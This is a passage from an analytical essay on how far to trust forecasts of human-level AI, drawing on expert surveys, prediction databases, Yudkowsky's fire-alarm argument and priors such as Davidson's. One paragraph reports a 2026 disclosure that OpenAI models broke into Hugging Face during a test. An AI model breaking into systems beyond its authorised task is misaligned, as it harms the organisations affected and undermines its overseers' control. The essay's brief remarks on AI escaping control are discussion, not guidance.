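With no successes in five trials, that is 1/7, or about 14%. Both calculations treat the booms as repeated trials with the same unknown chance of success. That is hard to justify for the 1820s and the 2010s, unless the power of the machines doesn't affect whether they can replace people.

Hanson gives a separate argument for why the booms led to so little in his earlier blog post *This Time Isn't Different*, which Afflictor quotes in *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs*. He argues that jobs differ enormously in how good a machine must be to displace the worker. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the required performance is spread evenly over twenty orders of magnitude. Each tenfold improvement in machines then displaces 5% of the original jobs, and if a tenfold improvement takes five years, 1% of the original jobs are lost each year.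 Machines can therefore improve exponentially for decades while the labour market changes slowly.

The argument fails if many jobs lie close together on the scale, as they might if automating most of them required the same general skill. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, a review of Martin Ford's book *Rise of the Robots*, Hanson (2015) replied that computer prices had fallen dramatically for seventy years while the rate of job displacement held fairly steady. He therefore saw no particular reason to expect a large clump of jobs just ahead. That is reasonable, but displacement would also have been steady if there were a clump that machines had not yet reached.

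"Many have cried this wolf before," Hanson wrote in the review. He backed his doubts with two bets. He staked $1,200 to win $100 that labour's share of US income would not fall below 40% by 2025, and $1,000 to win $50 that computers and electronics hardware would not exceed 5% of US output by then. These bets break even at probabilities of 12/13 and 20/21, so Hanson must have been at least 92% sure of the first prediction and 95% sure of the second.

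He also roughly estimated when human-level AI would arrive. He had asked experienced researchers how far their own subfields had come in twenty years, and a typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, many subfields would need two to four centuries, and a broadly capable machine would take longer. Hanson acknowledged that his survey was small and informal. Four years later, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, he still thought that from the outside, the boom looked no different from earlier ones. In a passage quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he put the probability that a single AI system would suddenly outgrow its owners' control at much less than 1%.

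In his 2026 Overcoming Bias post *This Time Is Always Different*, Hanson writes that the last few centuries have brought many huge changes, most of them unprecedented by some measure. People who want to stop AI point out that it is faster, smarter or wider in its effects than earlier inventions. Hanson replies that AI still belongs in the same class as earlier big changes, and that regions which blocked such changes did badly on average. He regards AI systems as humanity's descendants, and he expects them to differ from people and to win when the two conflict.

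One reader thought Hanson had changed his mind about how far away advanced AI was, and another asked whether he now expected a different timescale. One reply, apparently from Hanson, was "I said nothing about timescales here." So the post does not show that he has abandoned his estimate of centuries. But he has changed what he compares AI to. In 2015 he grouped it with past scares about automation, in which the great change did not come, whereas in 2026 he groups it with great changes that did come and that people mostly survived and welcomed. The first group suggests a low probability that AI will transform the world. The second can't be used to estimate that probability, because it includes only transformations that happened.

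### Ninety-five dated predictions

Famous forecasts may be unrepresentative, so a larger collection is useful. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 95 predictions of when roughly human-level AI would be created. The experts disagreed considerably. The most common predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made.

Vinge gave specific years because "thirty years from now" means a later date each time someone repeats it, and this cluster raises the same worry. If people in 1970, 1990 and 2010 all say "twenty years", the number probably reflects what feels like a natural distance for a prediction, near enough to be interesting but too far off to be proved wrong soon. Armstrong and colleagues reported no convergence in the predicted dates. However, the cluster describes the collection as a whole, and a forecaster who had good reasons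 to say "twenty years" would also fall into it.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which would suggest that expertise in AI does not help people predict when it will arrive. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this false finding to an error in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet. The clue, AI Impacts explained on its blog, was that the public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Sotala agreed in his own *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), writing that he had coded the data in one way and that a misunderstanding about what the data meant let the false conclusion into the paper. He pointed out that Grace could catch the mistake because he and Armstrong had made their data freely available.

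The correction removes this comparison as evidence that experts predict no better than non-experts, but it does not show that they predict better. The 2014 paper had already repeated the mistaken finding, but it also contains case studies that do not rely on the spreadsheet. In one, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, who founded the field of AI, were very wrong about how quickly it would progress. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider whom AI researchers disliked, foresaw its difficulties well. Armstrong and colleagues judge that, by any reasonable measure available at the time, the Dartmouth group should have looked far more reliable than Dreyfus.

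### Why people promise so much so early

Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente reviewed research on technological promises in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). They treat an expectation as something that affects the present, whether or not it turns out to be true. A new field has few products to show, so its members describe a future to win grants, investors, recruits and partners. Once enough people accept the description, funders expect results, researchers who had doubts end up working towards that future, and rival groups join in because they fear being left behind. Expectations tend to be highest early on, when there is least evidence to restrain them, and disappointment often follows.

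If a field's need for money and allies determines how grand its members' forecasts are, those forecasts are uninformative. This can happen without anyone lying. Researchers who believe in the field's promise are better recruiters than those who don't, so they may make most of the forecasts.

A prediction can help to bring about what it describes. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he expected this to continue. Chip companies later planned their research around a version of his forecast, partly because each assumed that its competitors would keep up, so the forecast's success was not due to foresight alone.

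Confidence also varies with a person's distance from the work. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the engineers of missile guidance systems, found what he called a certainty trough. The people who produced the technical knowledge knew its weaknesses, and outsiders hostile to the programme doubted it, but those committed to the technology but not involved in producing the knowledge had few doubts. Strauss, an administrator and former banker, promised abundant electricity, while Suits, who ran a research laboratory, warned about the cost, so a listener who heard only the most confident people would have learned the least about the reactors.

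### Whether "they always say this" is a good argument

Some predictions of total change came true. In 1801 the English physician Edward Jenner wrote that vaccination must end in the annihilation of smallpox. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Jenner gave no date, and for well over a century a sceptic could have dismissed his prediction as the kind of claim doctors always make.

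People also remember failed forecasts better, because a confident forecast that went wrong is funny, while one that came true soon looks obvious. Writers who collect old predictions usually want to warn readers against trusting new ones. The surviving record can therefore badly understate how often forecasts came true. Suppose people make 100 forecasts of total change and 20 come true, but collectors preserve half of the failures and only a tenth of the successes. Readers will find 40 failures and 2 successes, and will estimate a success rate of about 5% when it was 20%.

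Predictions that an invention will transform society can be wrong most of the time and still carry information, because most inventions attract no such predictions. If 10 of 10,000 inventions transform society, and people predict total change for 9 of those 10 and for 1% of the rest, there would be 9 true forecasts and about 100 false ones. More than nine in ten forecasts would be wrong, but hearing one would still raise the probability that an invention will transform society from 0.1% to about 8%.

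This helps today's forecasters less than it seems to. People who hear predictions about AI already know that it is a striking technology, so the useful comparison is with other striking technologies. The telegraph, the aeroplane, nuclear power and the internet all attracted talk of total change, so more such talk about AI is only very weak evidence that the change will happen. It is also no reason to become more confident that it won't.

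Hanson himself wrote in 2015 that robots would plausibly take pretty much all jobs in the long run. If he is right, every forecast that this will happen soon will be wrong until it is near. People would see a long run of failed forecasts whether the event was still to come or was never going to happen. Like Good's missed date, these failures are mainly evidence against the predicted timing.

Any estimate also depends on which cases go into it, and Armstrong and colleagues note that people who reason from past cases rarely justify grouping those cases together. Krugman, looking at productivity, objects to relying only on electrification, which brought large benefits after a long delay. He would give equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which was not driven by radical new technologies, and to the information technology boom, which faded sooner than people had hoped. Slow Boring's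 *Will A.I. take your job?* argues that economists who dismiss fears of automation rely too heavily on the 250 years since the industrial revolution began, a small part of human history. Fisher and Severini think much of the argument about AI's future is a disagreement about how to interpret the past, which technical knowledge of AI cannot settle.

The cases above do not support a single number. Counting Adams, there are eight: his straight line, the telegraph, the aeroplane, nuclear power, the internet, the Triple Revolution, Simon's machines and expert systems. None of the forecasts came true as stated, so Laplace's rule gives the next such forecast a 10% chance of coming true. Adding Jenner as a success raises the estimate to 18%. Leaving him out but counting the telegraph, the aeroplane and the internet as successes, because they did change how people live, raises it to 40%. The evidence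 about AI is the same in all three calculations. To get a better estimate, a historian would have to list inventions without regard to their fame or effects, and only then look up what people had predicted for each.

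## Whether expert opinion changes as the event comes closer

If Hanson is right that robots will eventually take nearly all jobs, a long run of wrong forecasts will end with a correct one. It would help to know whether experts will sound any different by then. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that most won't. He was answering people who wanted to wait for a clear sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near before working on its dangers. AGI usually means AI that can do about as wide a range of intellectual work as a person can.

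### The smoke-filled room

The essay starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while the experimenters let smoke into the room. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three ordinary students, and in five of the groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a student alone, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.25³, or 98%.

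According to Yudkowsky, each student tried to look calm while glancing at the others, who were also trying to look calm. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thought no event short of a working AGI would do the same for AI.

The students who stayed gave a different account, telling the experimenters they had decided there was no fire. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. If they were sincere, the presence of others changed what they believed as well as what they were willing to show. In that case, an anonymous survey of AI researchers would not remove the effect, because respondents would honestly report opinions that their colleagues' calm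 had already shaped.

### "Fifty years away"

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. By Yudkowsky's account, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Fermi supervised the first one in 1942.

Yudkowsky thinks that when experts say "fifty years", they usually mean "I don't see how to do this", which they can sincerely say whether the event is fifty years away or two. Progress depends on the few people who know the most, and most experts are not among them. Experts also judge a task's difficulty by the tools they have now, and such judgements can quickly go out of date. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how AI models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.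 An expert who had tested them without that prompt would have underestimated them.

At one conference, most members of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, panelists tentatively named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence that AGI was decades away had not come from any model of how the field was progressing.

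He is in effect claiming that expert opinion has a likelihood ratio near 1. If he is right, hearing most experts say that AGI is decades away gives a listener almost no reason to think it less likely to arrive within five years.

Yudkowsky's two anecdotes can't establish that experts say the same thing whether an event is near or far off. He picked Wright and Fermi because they turned out to be wrong, and a likelihood ratio also depends on how often experts say "fifty years" when the event really is fifty years off. Fermi also left a 10% chance that a chain reaction was possible, which was not small for something so important. Another physicist, Leo Szilard, had patented the idea of a chain reaction in 1934, and by 1939 he was urging colleagues to keep their results secret. Asking Szilard would have been informative, but Yudkowsky replies that nobody knows beforehand whom to ask. He accepts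 that people inside the leading project do change their minds, and that three months before Fermi achieved a chain reaction, he no longer thought it was decades away.

### Grace's reply

In *Beyond Fire Alarms*, a reply to the essay, Katja Grace (2021), who leads AI Impacts, tentatively accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react to danger, but doubts that fire alarms solve the problem. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, the people sitting with actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing.

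Grace thinks that groups usually become worried gradually. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person says yes a little more anxiously, and somebody gets up to look. Each remark makes the next one less embarrassing. Concern about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA grew in roughly this way, starting with a few worried scientists, and people took precautions without any single event that convinced everyone. She also points out that the smoke was harmless, so perhaps the students who were alone overreacted, rather than the groups underreacting.

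Yudkowsky expected opinion about AGI to stay about as muddled as it was until very near the end, while Grace expected evidence and discussion to keep changing it. Their disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Yudkowsky allowed that a flood of striking results might eventually lead some sober experts to say "fifteen years". He firmly ruled out only a sign that everyone would accept, and so far he has been right about that. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, AI systems have passed the benchmarks that people once proposed as alarms, and few people took this to mean that AGI was imminent.

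### Four surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys asking researchers who publish at leading AI venues when machines will be able to outperform human workers. Some respondents estimate when there will be a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others, chosen at random, estimate when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply.

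The dates below come from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and, for the latest round, Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The 2016 date for all occupations is Yudkowsky's figure of 121 years, converted to a calendar year. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents.

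| Year of answers | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024, so it does not measure how opinion has responded to the models of 2025 and 2026.

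The time researchers expected until HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. This is good evidence against the crudest version of the claim that experts always sound the same, in which they would always say "forty-five years" and the predicted date would move one year later every year.

Even if the researchers had always forecast the event to be the same number of years away, that would not have proved that they were ignorant. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, regardless of what happened before, the expected wait is always twenty years, even just before the event, so someone who knew everything there was to know about it would keep forecasting twenty years.

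The wording of the question affected the forecasts more than eight years of AI progress did. The HLMI date moved by 19 years, while the gap between the HLMI and occupations dates was never less than 56 years. The occupations date is also the later of the two, though it should be the same or earlier, because no occupation should be left over once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey are not sure why the gap is so large. One possible cause is the order of the questions. In the 2016 survey, people given the occupations version began by estimating when machines would take over several particular jobs, including one they expected to be automated especially late, and may then have felt obliged to give an even later date for "all occupations".

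Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date became two years earlier, while the occupations date became 26 years later. Both have moved earlier in each survey since 2022. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about when such AI will arrive, but they support the claim that opinion shifted after 2022.

Some of that shift may come from a change in who answered. AI Impacts recruited researchers from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023, and it surveyed a new sample each time. About 10% of the researchers invited to the latest round replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at these venues. If Yudkowsky is right that the best-informed people see such an event coming first, the surveys probably miss many of those people.

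### A panel and a forecasting website

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel, which makes it easier to tell whether people have changed their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, as well as members of the public. Sarma and colleagues report that the panel's median expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century", well short of an industrial revolution.

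The institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a rapid scenario. The average answer was 23%, and the institute first reported this as though it were the probability of the scenario. It restored the original wording after a reader objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The two figures can differ widely, because an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario is also certain that most of the panel won't.

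The institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* that in spring 2026 the panel's median expert forecast AGI for 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The related question of whether AGI will exist before 2100 will be answered yes only if most panellists agree that it does. If Yudkowsky is right that experts will keep disagreeing until very late, they could reach that agreement well after AGI is built.

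Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, gives much earlier dates. In 2020 its forecasters put the first general AI system about fifty years away, but by the end of 2024 their median date was 2031. By July 2026 it had moved slightly later, to October 2032, although AI systems had improved a great deal in the meantime. Slow progress in robotics could explain the later date even if the new systems impressed the forecasters, because the system in the Metaculus question must also assemble a complicated model car. The Metaculus date and the panel's date are 18 years apart, but they are forecasts of different events.

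Other forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project, whose members published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, moved its dates later towards the end of that year. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the project's November 2026 update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Such changes count against the idea that these forecasters say the same thing whatever happens, but they don't show that the most recent date is right. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

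### Bengio before and after ChatGPT

On 23 January 2022, the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* reported claims that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029 and would be a billion times smarter by mid-century. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural network research, replied the next day in *Superintelligence*, a post on his website. He wrote that there was "no scientific basis" for such predictions and that readers should trust them less the more precise they seemed. CTV News published the same text on 1 February as *Could AI one day be smarter than the human brain?* (2022).

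OpenAI released ChatGPT ten months later. In July 2023 Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human level, from decades or even centuries to between a few years and a few decades. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he would really like someone to convince him that there was no need to worry. By September 2026 he had co-written a paper with Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others that urged governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

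He changed his mind less than the contrast suggests. In 2022 he was already confident that people could build AI smarter than themselves, and he wanted governments to regulate it right away because nobody knew how fast it would advance. He doubted the article's claim that it could be wildly smarter, and he objected to precise dates. His later estimate is still a wide range, but he changed how much probability he gave to the next few years.

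A scientist publicly abandoning an earlier estimate is better evidence than an enthusiast repeating one, because the scientist has some reputation to lose. But people tell Bengio's story because he changed his mind. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, saw the same systems and was not persuaded that they would lead to human-level intelligence.

### The singularity announcements of 2026

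By the summer of 2026 some heads of AI companies were saying that the event had already begun. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in May that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk then said on X that the singularity had arrived, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said much the same a few weeks later, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. All three have a commercial interest in the claim. Jensen Huang has one too, because his company Nvidia sells the chips that AI systems run on, but he called such talk "made up".

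The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that none of them had defined what they meant. This is a serious problem because "singularity" has at least three meanings in current use. The Week defines it as the point at which people can no longer keep up with how fast AI improves itself. Axios defines it as the point when machines begin to speed up their own development, and Vinge defined it as the point beyond which existing models of the future fail. A programming assistant that saved its developers an afternoon would arguably meet Axios's definition. Vinge's is much stronger, and anyone who makes detailed business plans for 2030 shows that they don't expect existing models to fail by then.

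Marcus also said that, however one looks at it, "we just are not actually there yet". He pointed out that people can still shut the systems off and that employers who boast of replacing staff with AI have quietly rehired people. Both observations are evidence against a singularity in which AI has escaped human control, but not against one in which AI merely speeds up AI research. Marcus added that if there ever is a single moment that later generations call the singularity, it won't come in this decade. Nobody can score that forecast either until he chooses a definition of the singularity.

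Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where whoever crosses the event horizon can never return but notices nothing at the time. If he is right, daily life is about equally likely to feel normal whether or not we have crossed such a point, so sceptics can't use that feeling as evidence. People who announce the singularity can't rely on their own impressions either. An astronaut who knew a black hole's mass could calculate where its horizon was, and someone who says that AI has crossed a similar line needs a comparable measurement. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, and he compared current AI to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

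Researchers disagree even about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five. But 52.4% said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. These figures add up to about 118%, so at least 18% of the researchers said both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it already existed or would within five years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence needed a breakthrough.

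The poll is small and doesn't track the same people over time. Its results fit Yudkowsky's prediction that experts would still be arguing at the end. But experts would also be arguing if the end were decades away, so their disagreement is very weak evidence about the date.

### Evidence or publicity

Opinion has clearly moved, but evidence about AI and publicity about AI have tended to arrive together. ChatGPT gave researchers a capable system to try out and also drew heavy press coverage to AI. The same thing happened in 2026. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr as *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, describes how fears of catastrophe entered public awareness after OpenAI disclosed in late July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The break-in was evidence about what AI systems can do, but The Week reports that two University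 of Sydney professors, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, read it as a security failure at OpenAI rather than a sign of superintelligence.

In spring 2022, Google and DeepMind published strong results from two new models, PaLM and Gato, which specialists noticed but most of the public did not. Forecast dates on Metaculus then became much earlier, months before ChatGPT was released, which suggests that those forecasters were responding to the research. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed that summer still gave 2059, while those it surveyed in October 2023 gave 2047. Many researchers therefore seem to have changed their forecasts only after AI became famous. They may have been following the publicity, but they had also had the chance to use ChatGPT and the stronger GPT-4, and trying a system is a good way to learn about it.

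Researchers' answers about danger suggest that they were not simply repeating the news. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a widely reported statement that AI might cause human extinction. Yet the median researcher's probability of an extremely bad outcome was still 5% that October, as it had been in 2016 and 2022. According to Portfolio, it rose to 10% only in the December 2024 survey. This evidence is not strong. People tend to give round numbers, so many individual answers can rise before the median jumps from 5% to 10%.

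The less likely publicity alone was to cause the shift, the more a listener should learn from it. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener gives HLMI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, and that a shift as large as the one after 2022 had a probability of 0.6 if HLMI will arrive by then. If publicity alone would often produce such a shift, its probability might be 0.3 even if HLMI won't arrive by then. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and the listener's probability of HLMI by 2035 rises to 33%. If publicity alone would hardly ever produce such a shift, and the 0.3 were instead 0.1, the ratio would be 6 and the listener's probability would rise to 60%.

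A survey could measure how much experts' forecasts respond to evidence rather than publicity. Researchers could give a random half of the respondents a summary of recent test results and the other half excited news stories that contain no results, then compare the dates the two groups predict. They could also ask the same people every few months when AI will be able to do particular tasks. Some would be tasks on which AI had improved with little publicity, and others would be tasks that had received a lot of publicity although AI had not improved on them. Experts who follow the evidence would predict earlier dates for the first group of tasks and keep their dates for the second group the same.

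## How likely unprecedented change is before any evidence about AI

The earlier examples used priors of 1% and 20% only to keep the arithmetic simple. A real prior is harder to choose, because there are no past arrivals of superintelligence to count. Forecasters have counted other things instead, such as years of AI research, centuries of human history and doublings of the world economy.

### Counting the years without AGI

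Laplace's rule of succession, which gave a one-in-seven chance of success after Hanson's five failed booms, represents complete ignorance by treating every chance of success between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first trial. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Someone who knew only that the sun had risen on three mornings would put the chance of a fourth sunrise at 4/5.

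Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He dated AI research from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop and treated the 64 years to 2020 as 64 failed trials. After *n* failures, the rule gives the chance that the next *m* trials will also fail as

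```
(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)
```

With *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, that is 65/81, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. Someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year. If they had counted each day as a trial instead of each year, the chance would have been 365/366. By 2020, counting either days or years gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. The estimate still depended heavily on the starting date. It falls to 7% if the trials began around 1820, when Charles Babbage was starting to design calculating machines, and rises to 43% if they began in 2000.

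Davidson therefore lets the user choose four inputs: the probability of success on the first trial, the date when trials began, the unit that counts as a trial, and a number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/*k*, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

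```
m / (n + m + k − 1)
```

Laplace's rule is the case where *k* = 2. If *k* = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

To choose *k*, Davidson considered how often success comes to technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and how often a technology transforms work and society. He favoured first-trial probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100 for a calendar year. He also tried counting percentage increases in the total work done by AI researchers or in the computing power ("compute") used to develop the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so a few calendar years would contain many trials. His estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were:

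| Basis for counting trials | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's overall estimate mixes the three bases, with an initial weight of 30% on each and 10% on AGI being impossible. It gives a probability of AGI of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave from 1% to 18% by 2036. He set the weights by intuition and warned that other people would get different answers.

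Across much of that range, the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence that it is far away. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 failures lower the chance of success in the next year only to 1/364. Someone who thinks the probability of AGI by 2036 is much less than 5% must therefore have started with a very low prior. Davidson points out that such a prior means expecting, before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

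The estimate also changes as the deadline approaches. If nothing built by the end of 2026 counts as AGI, the 4% calendar-year estimate falls to 10/379, or 2.6%, almost entirely because ten years remain instead of sixteen.

In the LessWrong discussion of Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), which explains the framework with diagrams, one reader called the framework useless because research has no clear "first trial" whose probability could inform estimates for later ones. Davidson accepts that research is not literally a series of independent trials. He treats the formula as a way to describe beliefs about how much time, labour or computing developing AGI will take, and argues that another formula with similar inputs would give similar answers. That is a fair defence of the formula, but the inputs remain just as subjective. Davidson's 8% prior is for AGI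 alone. If a person thought there was an even chance that AGI would soon lead to unprecedented change, their prior for both by 2036 would be about 4%.

### One century among thousands

In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill asked whether people today are the most influential who will ever live, roughly in the sense that resources spent on doing good can achieve more now than at any other time. If humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, and each of those 10,000 centuries is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for this one is 1 in 10,000. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to raise that to an even chance. MacAskill doubted that the available arguments were nearly that strong, and he was suspicious of the conclusion because it flatters the people who reach it.

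Like Laplace's rule, this argument depends on the unit chosen. The present century is one of about 3,000 since *Homo sapiens* appeared, but roughly 7% of all the people ever born are alive now. A person picked at random from history is therefore much more likely to be alive now than a century picked at random is to be the present one.

A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued that if the number of people interested in when AGI will arrive grows exponentially, most of them will live shortly before it does. If the number doubles every ten years, half of them would live in the decade before AGI. But someone in 1966 could have made the same argument and would have been wrong. Most people who ever use the argument would be right, even though people using it in most decades would be wrong, and none of them can tell which group they are in.

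Toby Ord, another philosopher, gave MacAskill a reason not to assign every century the same chance. People in an early century can settle matters for all later ones, for example by causing human extinction.

Holden Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that the present is unusual whatever happens next. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would become about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times larger. The galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Growth was also far slower for nearly all of the past. The present rate therefore belongs to a brief period, which must end in a slowdown, a collapse or even faster growth that later stops.

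This greatly weakens the 1-in-10,000 prior. Suppose fast growth lasts about 100 centuries in total and the most influential century is certain to be one of them. The prior for this century then rises to 1 in 100. But Karnofsky's calculation doesn't show which of the three endings is coming, and a long slowdown would fit it as well as an intelligence explosion would. In a later post, *Forecasting Transformative AI: What's the Burden of Proof?*, he drew on Davidson's estimates and the history of economic growth to argue that we shouldn't assign a tiny prior to transformative AI this century.

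Transformative AI is a weaker claim than MacAskill's, because AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did without making this the most influential century of all time. Change on that scale has happened about twice in the last 120 centuries, with farming and with industry. Laplace's rule gives the next century a chance of 3/122, or 2.5%, which is low but about 250 times 1 in 10,000. Like the other counts, this one depends on its starting date, and starting in 1700 would give a much higher figure.

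Williams is sceptical of the superintelligence view by default because it predicts the largest and fastest change in human history within a few years, and such changes are rare. Yet he expects transformative AI himself. He told Yascha Mounk, in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, that the AI revolution would be at least as large as the industrial revolution and would take much less time. Since he predicts a large change despite the rarity of such changes, rarity alone can't be enough to dismiss somebody who predicts a still larger or faster one.

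Williams invokes the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which is just Bayes' rule if "extraordinary" means improbable. In *Beware Change-Blocking Priors*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that people often call a claim extraordinary only because it would have large consequences. People raised the maxim against meteorites, continental drift and bacteria that cause ulcers. Hanson suggests that academic groups whose funding depends on existing beliefs have a motive to demand more evidence for claims that would upset those beliefs. He makes an exception for claims that contradict well-established deep theories, and he concedes that people who want large changes have more reason to fake evidence for them. A forecaster who considers an intelligence explosion improbable needs a reason other than the enormous consequences it would have.

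In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a related mistake. He used to say that, for all he knew, human-level AI might take thousands of years, and he thought this expressed extreme uncertainty. He now thinks he put the burden of proof only on those who expected dramatic change. Someone who had no idea when human-level AI would arrive should also have given some probability to the next decade.

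Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the normal technology view, argue in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base costly policies on estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, because no validated method produces them. They compare these estimates to an unexplained 80% forecast that aliens will land within ten years. Davidson's prior is better explained than the alien forecast and concerns AGI rather than extinction, but he also chose its weights by intuition. The criticism applies equally to a sceptic's estimate of 0.1%. It is a good reason to report how much an estimate changes when its inputs change, as Davidson did.

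### Why an exponential always seems about to explode

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that information technology had been improving exponentially for decades and would soon transform human life. The technology writer Kevin Kelly replied a year later in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He pointed out that the steep part of an exponential curve always appears at the end of the chart, whatever date that is.

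A quantity grows exponentially if it increases by the same percentage every year. If its value at time *t* is x(t) and its growth rate is *g*, its value *s* years later is

```
x(t + s) = e^(g·s) · x(t)
```

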